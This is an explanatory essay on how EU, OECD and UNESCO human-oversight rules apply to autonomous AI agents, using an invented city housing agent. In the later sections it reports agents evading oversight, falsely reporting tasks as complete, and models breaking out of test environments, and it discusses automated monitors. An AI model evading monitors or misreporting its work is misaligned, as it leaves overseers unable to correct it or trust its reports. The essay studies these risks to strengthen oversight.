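# What human-centric AI requires once systems act as autonomous agents

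## The principles, the texts they stand in, and what an AI agent is

Human-centric AI is the policy aim that artificial intelligence (AI) should serve people and respect their rights, dignity and autonomy. The phrase appears in European Union law and in a recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, pursues the same aim but describes it in terms of human dignity and human rights.

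Two narrower ideas, human agency and human oversight, make the aim concrete. Human agency is people's ability to make informed choices of their own and have them take effect. For example, a tenant has agency when she can learn why the city refused her rent support and contest the refusal. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people understand, direct, correct or stop an AI system in use, such as an official's power to overrule the city's software.

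Most of the principles' wording dates from 2018 to 2021, before AI agents came into wide use. How far it applies to agents depends on who owes the duty, in which cases, and whether anyone can enforce it. General discussions of keeping humans in control tend to skip these details.

### What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through tools, with limited human involvement at each step. Tools are other software that the agent can operate, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system. A system that collects the pay slips for a rent support application, fills in the form and submits it is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to apply is not.

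Companies and researchers use the term "AI agent" loosely, often as a synonym for "agentic AI". To clarify the vocabulary, the OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares existing definitions with the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs (typically actions), and only four mention data or input. Autonomy is the other feature that most of the definitions share.

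The OECD's experts also distinguish AI agents from agentic AI. According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down a task, collaborate and work for extended periods with minimal human supervision. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a product sold as one agent may start others while it works. "AI agent" can cover both cases, and "sub-agent" can refer to an agent that does part of another agent's task.

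For a reader of the legal texts, the paper's more useful distinction is between autonomy and agency. As PPC Land summarises it, autonomy is a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement, whereas agency involves setting goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat acts without human involvement but cannot reason about goals. Present-day agents fall in between, because a person sets the goal and the agent works out intermediate goals, including some nobody anticipated.

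The law has a term for a system's autonomy but not for its agency, a word the policy texts use for people. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with a capability to operate without human intervention. A rule that gets stricter as autonomy increases will therefore reflect how little a person takes part in each step, but not obviously how freely the system picks its intermediate goals.

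The OECD paper grades autonomy of action in four levels. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to act. At the next, the system proposes an action and proceeds if a person approves. At the medium level it acts unless a person steps in, and at the high level it acts with no human involvement. One agent can operate at several levels at once. For example, it might search files freely, send letters unless someone objects, and pay out money only after approval. The level therefore applies to each permission, and describing the whole agent as "highly autonomous" hides these differences.

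Long tasks, delegation and speed are the features of agents that strain oversight the most. An agent may work for hours or days, and its trajectory, the whole sequence of steps it takes on a task, can contain hundreds of searches, messages and calculations before it reaches a decision. An early mistake can affect every later step, and a person who sees only the decision may find nothing wrong. When an agent delegates, the system a person supervises may not be the one that did the work. The OECD's definitions do not mention speed, but agents can easily work fast when they do not have to wait for a person to act at each step.

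### A housing office with an agent

An invented example makes the clauses easier to test. A city in an EU member state handles applications for housing assistance, which covers rent support, help with arrears, and temporary accommodation for people about to lose their homes. The city buys an AI agent from a software company. The agent reads each application, writes to the applicant for missing documents, looks up income and tenancy records and applies the city's rules. Then it grants, refuses, reduces or ends the assistance, sends the decision letter and instructs the payment system. It makes 2,000 such decisions a day.

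Some files take a minute, while others stay open for days as the agent waits for a landlord to reply. The agent uses sub-agents to check income and tenancy, and one of them belongs to another company. Before the agent acts, city staff write its mandate, which sets out its goals, limits, permissions and the conditions for asking a person.

Two thousand decisions in an eight-hour day is one every 14.4 seconds. If a caseworker needed fifteen minutes to check one file properly, checking all of them would take 500 hours a day. The city would need more than sixty full-time caseworkers, the staffing it bought the agent to avoid.

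The AI Act calls the software company the provider, because it develops the system and markets it or puts it into service. The city is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The Act gives the applicant no such title, though recital 13 notes that use of a system may affect people other than the deployer.

The agent is also very likely a high-risk system, which would make it subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. Recital 58 specifically mentions housing assistance. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The agent would be unlikely to qualify, because it can refuse a family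 a place to sleep.

### The 2019 guidelines and the three loops

The European wording comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group appointed by the European Commission. Its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. This requirement begins with the statement, reproduced in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making". They should do so by supporting the user's agency and allowing for human oversight.

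The group offered three models of oversight, which ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* lists in its summary of the document. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

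If the city held each of the housing office's decisions for an hour before it took effect, so that a caseworker could intervene in any of them, a human would be in the loop. Caseworkers are on the loop if they helped set the rules before launch and now monitor refusal rates on a screen. A city council is in command if it decides that the agent may grant assistance but never refuse it. These models can be used together, and the guidelines do not require choosing one.

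The expert group's definition of human-in-the-loop requires only that someone be able to intervene, although in everyday use the phrase often means that a person approves each decision. The one-hour hold would meet the definition even on a day when no caseworker opened a file. The group wrote that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and it did not treat this model as an ideal that the others fall short of.

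In exchange, the group asked that, other things being equal, a system be tested more extensively and governed more strictly the less oversight a person can exercise over it. An organisation can therefore partly replace oversight with evidence it gathers beforehand and with institutional control. The group did not specify how much testing would make up for a caseworker who sees one file in a hundred, or whether there are decisions for which oversight cannot be replaced in this way.

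Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27*, a law firm's copy of the AI Act's text, describes the guidelines as "seven non-binding ethical principles". It explains human agency and oversight as meaning that AI is a tool that serves people and that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

### The AI Act: what its recitals add

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Its numbered articles are legally binding. The recitals at the front give the legislators' reasons, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force of their own. Much of the Act's best-known language on human-centric AI is in the recitals.

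Recital 6 is the clearest case. The legislators wrote there that AI "should be a human-centric technology" and "a tool for people" whose final purpose is to improve human lives. Whether "tool" fits a system that acts for days without its user is open to dispute. Either way, the sentence on its own doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

*Recital 73* is more concrete and contains the passage that best suits agents. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that a system is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the ..." and responds to its human operator. For the housing agent, such a constraint could be a spending cap inside the payment system that the agent cannot lift. Article 14, which contains the binding rules on oversight, has no such clause, so a provider that left out the cap would break the law only if a court read the requirement into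 the article's more general words.

### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its AI Act Service Desk, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" for as long as they are in use. For agents, the word "effectively" makes it hard to defend a dashboard that shows 250 decisions an hour. The period of use plausibly covers an agent's whole trajectory, including days when it has produced no decision for anyone to look at.

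Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that persist despite the section's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping. For those risks, oversight has to deal with errors that the other measures missed, and these are likely to be hard to spot.

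Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider builds them into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The expert group's 2019 guidelines accepted that oversight may be weak if other safeguards compensated for it, whereas Article 14(3) of the Act requires the oversight measures themselves to increase with autonomy and risk. A provider of a highly autonomous agent therefore could not satisfy the paragraph with test results alone. It could still argue about what more oversight means, since extra staff, better monitoring software and tighter permissions could all count as "commensurate".

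Paragraph 4 contains the detail. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people in charge of oversight are able, as appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system proposes;
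- to interpret its output correctly;
- to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The paragraph requires the provider to create these abilities but does not specify how often anyone must use them. It sets no share of decisions for review, no minimum number of overseers and no deadline for a person to look at a file. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" loosens the list further.

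Some of the abilities work differently when the system acts instead of advising. A caseworker can reverse a recommendation by ignoring it. To reverse a refusal that the agent has already sent, she must first learn that it exists, then withdraw the letter, cancel the payment instruction and undo whatever the applicant did on receiving them. Halting in a safe state also takes planning. If someone presses the stop button after the agent has ended a tenant's old entitlement but before it has opened the new one, the tenant is left with neither. The provider would have to design the system to complete both steps or undo the first.

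Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage. Paragraph 5 forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 gives housing applicants no comparable protection, so it does not require the city to have a person confirm each refusal. Other law may require this, especially Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which covers solely automated decisions.

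### Article 26: what the city must do

Article 26 applies to the city that runs the agent, while Article 14 applies to the company that makes it. Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. A trained clerk who can flag a bad refusal but needs a manager's signature to overturn it may not have enough. Paragraph 3 lets deployers organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has identified, so the city can decide how many overseers to use within those measures.

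The city must also use the agent according to the provider's instructions and monitor it on that basis. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk as defined in the Act, it must inform the provider and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and it must suspend the system. This goes further than Article 14(4), which requires only that people be able to stop the system. But the duty to suspend depends on the quality of the monitoring, because a deployer that monitors very little will seldom have reason to suspect a risk.

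Under paragraph 6, deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". This condition hardly matters for a program on the city's own servers, but it becomes important when another company's sub-agent did the income check and that company holds the record. Paragraph 11 requires the city to tell applicants that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system. As a public authority, the city must also meet registration duties and may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

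Companies that breach these duties face fines. Under the Act, each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, so the same failure in the housing office could lead to a fine for a city in one member state but not in another.

### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include the housing agent. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the articles because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess systems.

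A system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A city that launches its agent in November 2027 and doesn't change the design would have until that date. Few agents stay unaltered that long, though, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change.

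A related duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI literacy among the staff of providers and deployers. The omnibus softened it from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures that support its development.

The omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act. The term appears in a list of codes for the kinds of systems an assessment body may check, under a residual entry for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The entry creates no duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent. The guidelines that the Commission must issue on applying the high-risk requirements may be more useful in practice. After the omnibus, they must cover Article 26 as well as Article 14.

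### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G20 drew its own AI principles from it, and the OECD revised it in 2023 and again in May 2024. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to implement them. The principles address "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in a system's life, from developers to the organisations that operate it, so both the software company and the city are AI actors.

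Under principle 1.2(b), AI actors should put in place "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight". These should suit the context and the state of the art, and should also cover misuse and use outside the intended purpose. The words "such as" make human oversight an example of a safeguard, although plainly the leading one. Until 2024 the example was "capacity for human determination", which suggests that a person decides. The newer phrase is satisfied if people can make their own choices and supervise the system, so it more easily allows a housing office where the agent makes the decisions and caseworkers monitor them.

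Under Principle 1.4(b), which the OECD added in 2024, mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The principle does not specify who should override them. The OECD's background note, printed ahead of the Recommendation, describes the same change but adds that these actions happen "by human interaction". That phrase is not in the text the Council adopted, and the publication carries a notice that its additional material does not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries.

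Suppose the city installs an automated monitor, software (often another AI model) that screens an agent's activity and flags or blocks some of it. One night the monitor detects that refusals have doubled and shuts the agent down while no person is awake. This mechanism satisfies the operative wording of 1.4(b), but probably not the background note's wording. So 1.4(b) alone does not support the claim that a human must control the shutdown. But three missing words are a weak basis for a whole theory of machine oversight, because the Council also underlined that the principles are complementary and belong together as a whole, and 1.2(b) still includes human oversight.

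Under Principle 1.5, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles, according to their roles and the context. They should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that others can analyse the system's outputs and get answers to their inquiries. For an agent, traceability must cover the steps behind a decision as well as the final letter. If a tenant asks in March why the city refused her in January, someone must be able to reconstruct which records the agent consulted, what a sub-agent reported back and which rule the agent applied. Principle 1.5(c) adds continuing risk management at every phase of the system's life, with cooperation among suppliers, users and other parties where appropriate.

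### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislation or other measures their constitutions require. It addresses them both as regulators and as users of AI, and it offers ethical guidance to companies and other AI actors. UNESCO chose not to set a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. Its working description includes planning, control and varying degrees of autonomy, so it covers agents.

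Four paragraphs bear on oversight, and in places they are stricter than anything the EU made binding. Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or which may involve life and death. A person has to make these decisions, and being able to step in is not enough. Because the test depends on the consequences of a decision and not on the category of the system, it would divide the housing office's 2,000 files. The city can correct a miscalculated rent supplement with a back payment next month. But if it refuses a family emergency accommodation on the day of their eviction, a successful appeal twelve weeks later can't undo the weeks they spent without it. Sorting the files this way also takes judgement, and if the agent does the sorting, its errors can keep people who need a human decision from getting one.

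Under paragraph 36, humans may choose to rely on AI systems for reasons of efficacy, but the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains theirs, and an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. Life and death decisions should not, as a rule, pass to AI systems. None of the other texts treats delegation to machines as directly. The paragraph fits the idea of a mandate well, because a council that lets an agent award rent supplements up to a certain sum cedes control in a limited context. It leaves open whether the context is still limited when an agent runs an entire service and acts 2,000 times a day.

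Under paragraph 35, member states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to physical persons or existing legal entities. The word "existing" rules out making the agent responsible through some new form of legal personality. The paragraph also widens oversight beyond the individual supervisor to inclusive public oversight, as appropriate. In the city, that could involve the council, an ombudsman or a tenants' association with access to the figures. Paragraph 42 adds that responsibility and liability for decisions and actions based in any way on an AI system should always ultimately rest with AI actors, according to their role. Neither paragraph contains a method for dividing responsibility among the city, the software company and the owner of the sub-agent.

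### The demands side by side

The more demanding texts have less legal force. UNESCO's member states agreed that a person should make the hardest decisions, but the agreement is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is enforceable and requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a system like the housing agent, but it does not specify how often anyone must check on it. The AI Act entries below cover only high-risk systems.

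| Demand | Expert group guidelines | European Union's AI Act | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | People can make informed decisions about AI systems | Overseers can grasp capacities and limits, monitor operation and interpret output: 14(4)(a) and (c) | Meaningful information on capabilities, limits and, where feasible, the logic behind an output: 1.3 | A separate principle on transparency and explainability |
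| Direct | People decide whether, when and how to use the system (human-in-command) | Deployer follows the provider's instructions and organises oversight: 26(1) to (3). Hard limits on the system appear only in recital 73 | Capacity for human agency and oversight, as an example of a safeguard: 1.2(b) | Humans decide whether to cede control, in limited contexts: para 36 |
| Intervene | In every decision cycle (in the loop), or through design and monitoring (on the loop) | Overseers can intervene in operation: 14(4)(e) | Mechanisms to override or repair, with no human named: 1.4(b) | A person makes the final decision where effects are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death: para 26 |
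| Stop | People can decide against using the system in a given situation | Stop button or similar, ending in a safe state: 14(4)(e). Deployer must suspend use on grounds of risk: 26(5) | Safe decommissioning as needed: 1.4(b) | No stop function in paras 26, 35, 36 or 42 |
| Reverse | People can override a decision | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse output: 14(4)(d) | Overriding: 1.4(b). Information that lets affected people challenge an output: 1.3 | Human decision beforehand, where reversal would be difficult: para 26 |
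| Answer for | Accountability, as a separate requirement | Provider and deployer each answer for their own duties. Deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months: 26(6) | AI actors, according to role, with traceable decisions: 1.5 | Always a physical person or existing legal entity: paras 35 and 42 |

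## Whether existing rules fit agents or assume tools

No duty in the AI Act mentions AI agents, and lawyers disagree about whether that matters. The European Commission holds that the Act's general definitions already cover them. Several legal scholars accept this but argue that the rules will not work well, because the legislators pictured a system that produces a result for a person to use. For the housing office, the Commission's view would mean that the city and its supplier can comply by designing and staffing the agent properly, but if the scholars are right, they may follow the text closely and still have little control over what the agent does.

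### The view that the rules fit

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, takes the position that agents are not a separate category of AI under the Act. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task, and usually has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The Act's definitions of general-purpose models and AI systems are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and the rules for both apply. These include the ban on harmful manipulation, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and the high-risk requirements where an agent falls into that class. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count in favour of the Commission designating it as a systemic risk, which brings further duties for its maker.

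The definition of an AI system is broad enough to support this. Article 3(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. These systems infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The housing agent meets every part of the definition. The Act's examples don't include sending an email or instructing a payment, but the list is open, and refusing rent support is a decision in any case.

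In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for companies that build agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) agree that the Act covers agents. They think legislators deliberately left out the word "agent" and regulated AI systems rather than technical architectures, so that they would not have to amend the definition whenever engineers changed their methods. The unsettled terminology supports this reading. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, is only now being amended in a way that should address what an agent is, and a definition written into the Act in 2021 would probably have described something else.

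Article 14(3) of the Act also ties the strength of oversight to a system's autonomy. Article 26(11), in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to inform people about Annex III systems "that make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. The legislators evidently expected some high-risk systems to make decisions rather than only advise.

The Act's coverage has a gap, though, because most of its demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that status depends partly on the purpose the provider intends. The housing agent is clearly high-risk, since the software company sells it for decisions on public assistance. The answer would be less clear if the city had bought a general office agent and a team leader had used it for rent applications. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an analysis of the Act by two policy researchers and a law professor,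 points out that nobody has settled whether the provider's description of the purpose determines if a system is high-risk.

The Commission addressed much of this worry in draft guidelines of May 2026. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, from instructions to contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Some systems will still be hard to classify. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI, although the Act's text was not yet final.

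In a Service Desk answer, the Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and leaves open whether the AI Office, its body that oversees general-purpose models, will need further strategies. A Commission spokesperson sounded more confident in September 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and reached real companies' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the spokesperson told reporters the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That remark concerned the Commission's powers over the makers of the most advanced models and does not address whether a caseworker can oversee a housing agent.

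Gianmarco Gori, one of the lawyers Soares interviewed, described the Act as "product legislation", built around the moments when a company places a product on the market or someone puts it into service. Product law works well for lifts and toys, but the critics start from the fact that agents, unlike those products, are not finished when they are released.

### The view that the rules apply but fail in practice

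*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act "applies to agents in principle, but falls short in practice". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's design rests on three unstated assumptions: that regulators can draw a boundary around a system when it enters use, that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the people who make it and the people who use it have clearly separate roles. The last assumption fits least well when an agent delegates tasks to other companies' agents.

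Gardhouse and colleagues' first example is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Accuracy requires a standard for telling correct results from incorrect ones, and many of the tasks people give to agents have no such standard. They give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, which may have to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so that no single allocation is unambiguously right.

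Only some of a housing office's decisions have a right answer. The software company can measure how often the agent is wrong about whether a household's income is below the limit, but there is no right answer to which of forty families should have the last six flats. The company could comply by declaring error rates for decisions like income checks and reporting something else for decisions like allocating flats, such as how often experienced caseworkers would have chosen differently. The danger is that the city mistakes 98 percent accuracy on income checks for the accuracy of the agent as a whole.

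Article 15 also requires robustness, which the critics consider more promising. Gardhouse and Oueslati complain that the Act narrows it to technical redundancy, such as backup systems, and misses subtler failures such as gradual shifts in objectives. But the text more broadly requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and redundancy is only one way a provider "may" achieve this. An agent that slowly loses track of its goal over a long task plausibly falls within those words, though they contain no method for preventing it.

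Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14(4), on human oversight, presupposes a form of control that providers will find hard to build. Overseers must be able to understand the agent's behaviour in real time, and someone must be able to halt or reverse its actions. Both are harder when the agent acts at software speed, because it may complete an action before anyone has looked.

A defender of the Act could reasonably reply that a product's failure to meet a rule does not by itself show that the rule is a bad fit. On this view, Article 14 sets a minimum standard. If nobody can build a housing agent that caseworkers can follow and correct, no company may sell one for this purpose until the engineering improves.

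That reply depends on somebody enforcing the minimum. The Act does not require official approval before a system goes on the market, and Gardhouse and colleagues stress that providers mostly assess their own compliance, while outsiders assess it only in limited circumstances. A company that interprets "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) generously can launch its agent, and an authority or a court will test that interpretation later, if at all. So the Act could in principle keep an unmanageable agent out of the housing office, but the company selling the agent first decides whether it complies.

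The critics also argue that deployers owe too little. They say providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". That unqualified claim is hard to reconcile with Article 26, which requires deployers to take measures to follow the provider's instructions. Their freedom to organise their own resources is for carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions require a caseworker to confirm every refusal of emergency accommodation, a city that skips this step is not following them.

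A weaker version of the claim still holds. Gardhouse and colleagues also write that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and an instruction to "ensure adequate supervision" would commit the city to very little. The amount of oversight tenants get therefore depends heavily on how specific the software company's instructions are. A company that sells its agent by promising fewer staff has a reason to keep those instructions vague.

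Agents may also try to evade oversight, which ordinary software does not do. Nannini and colleagues point out that a language model learns from text full of examples of people evading controls. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, may also have rewarded it for escaping the notice of a human or automated grader. An agent trained in this way might evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it. Nannini and colleagues also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed that it was not.

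If the housing agent reports that it has checked a tenancy record, a caseworker who relies on the report is in effect letting the agent supervise itself. Nannini and colleagues conclude that companies must build oversight as an external constraint, for example by making it technically impossible for the agent to perform a forbidden action. They see this as a way to comply with Article 14, not a reason to replace it. The critics and the defenders of the Act both think its general wording can cover the problem, but they disagree about how many companies will build this oversight without more precise rules.

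### When a changing agent becomes a new system

The assumption that risks stay stable causes the most trouble when an agent's behaviour drifts. Behavioural drift is a change in how a system acts during use that nobody decided to make. Suppose the housing agent keeps notes on closed files to handle later ones faster. In February several applicants from one block of flats submit forged pay slips, and the agent notes that documents from that address need extra proof. By May it asks every applicant from the block for three additional documents, and by July it refuses those who cannot supply them in time. The underlying model is the same as in January, the city has not changed its rules, and the software company has released no update.

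EU product law has a concept for changes after sale, but it suits discrete changes made by engineers better than the changes agents undergo. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system should count as a new one and undergo a new assessment. Its examples are a change of operating system and a change of software architecture.

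The legislators did consider systems that keep learning. The same recital says that automatic changes in how a system carries out its functions are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the outset. The software company might well have planned for its agent to learn which landlords reply late, but it could hardly claim to have planned for refusals to rise in a single block. If that rise affects the system's compliance, for instance because the agent now treats one group of residents unfairly, the city has been running an unassessed system since an unknown date between February and July.

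Nannini and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that high-risk agents "with untraceable behavioral drift cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". This applies to agents whose drift cannot be traced, not to all agents that adapt. A company that records each note the agent makes, and which later decisions relied on it, can compare the agent's current conduct with the conduct it assessed. It may then show that the change stayed within the planned range, or find that it did not. Without such records, the company cannot show that the change stayed within that range, so it cannot claim the exception for learning.

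Nannini and colleagues used the word "currently" in April 2026, but the high-risk requirements will not bind the housing agent's provider until December 2027 at the earliest. By their account, such agents would fail the requirements, but no company is breaching them yet. They advise starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The city's supplier would have to include the file of notes, which an engineer might otherwise regard as a convenience.

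Defenders of the existing rules could fairly answer that recital 128 leaves room for a workable solution. The company could set limits before launch, such as a maximum change in the refusal rate for any district, and reassess the system if it breaches them. But the recital gives no guidance on where to set the limits, so a provider could set them wide enough that it never has to reassess.

The city faces a similar problem with the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of public bodies. The city must identify who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and what it will do if those risks occur. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this as a one-off or periodic exercise that suits agents poorly. Deployers must update the assessment when circumstances change, so the duty is less static than this criticism suggests. But the city has to notice the change first,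 and a rise in refusals in one block would barely change total refusals across 2,000 decisions a day.

### What the word "tool" commits anyone to

The word "tool" in recitals 6 and 27 could mean that AI exists to serve people, or that it stays idle until a person uses it. An agent that works through the night on a tenant's behalf fits only the first meaning. The word looks like the plainest sign that the legislators had simpler systems in mind, but that reading depends on the second meaning.

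The wording favours reading "tool" as a description of AI's purpose, rather than as a thing that does nothing without its user. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 6*, the statement that AI "should serve as a tool for people" is followed directly by the aim of increasing human well-being. Recital 27, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, refers to a tool that serves people and respects their dignity and autonomy, then adds separately that it should function in a way people can control and oversee. That addition would be largely redundant if "tool" already had the second meaning. The definition in Article 3(1) also counts against the second meaning, since the legislators can hardly have expected every system with "varying levels of autonomy" to do nothing without its user.

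In recital 27, the legislators attribute this meaning of human agency and oversight to the 2019 expert group's guidelines. The group's own passage on that requirement calls for systems that support human autonomy and decision-making, and does not describe AI as a tool. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, reports the group's broader view that AI should augment, complement and empower people's cognitive abilities without subordinating them. The group also accepted human-on-the-loop oversight, in which people monitor a system without taking part in every decision, so it cannot have thought that a system must wait for a user.

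Even without the word "tool", the language of the 2019 guidelines does not fit agents comfortably. The guidelines' own word "support" is harder to apply to agents, because supporting someone's decision-making implies that the person still makes the decision. The housing agent decides about rent support in the caseworker's place, and the tenant who receives the money has made no decision that the agent supported. The tenant's life may be better for it, which is the aim in recital 6.

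UNESCO dealt with this more openly, since its Recommendation allows people to cede control in limited contexts. On that view, the housing agent can work alone and still be human-centric if the council chose to let it and kept its scope narrow. The AI Act has no general provision on ceding control. Article 14 sets out what a council's overseers must be able to do, but not which decisions the council may hand over. UNESCO's text is voluntary, so it cannot fill that legal gap, but it shows that governments could agree on a form of human-centric AI in which people hand over a task and the system carries it out on its own.

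The recitals are therefore weak evidence that the Act excludes or misdescribes agents. The articles are more informative, because in them treating AI as a tool affects what people must be able to do.

### Which demands presuppose a discrete output

The European Commission's text of Article 14(4) lists five abilities for human overseers, and it uses two different words for what they oversee. Points (a) and (e) refer to the system's "operation", while points (b), (c) and (d) refer to its "output". The difference matters little for a program that scores loan applications, because each score is a discrete output that a person can look at before acting on it. For an agent, "operation" can include every step it takes, whereas "output" may mean only the decision at the end.

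Point (a), which requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, does not depend on discrete outputs. But an agent's limitations are hard to describe. Gardhouse and colleagues recall an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A manual written after the first good week would not have listed these failures. A provider who builds on someone else's model has a further difficulty, because the Act does not oblige the model's maker to disclose enough detail about how the model behaves.

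Point (c), on interpreting output correctly, does assume that there is a finished output to interpret. A caseworker can apply it to a refusal letter, but she could interpret the letter correctly and still not know that the agent had misread a tenancy record two days earlier.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, and the legislators wrote that it matters "in particular" for systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions by people. The classic case is an official who signs whatever the software proposes. With the housing agent, there may be nothing to sign. An official can then over-rely on the agent by never opening the file, in which case an on-screen warning about trusting recommendations would not reach them.

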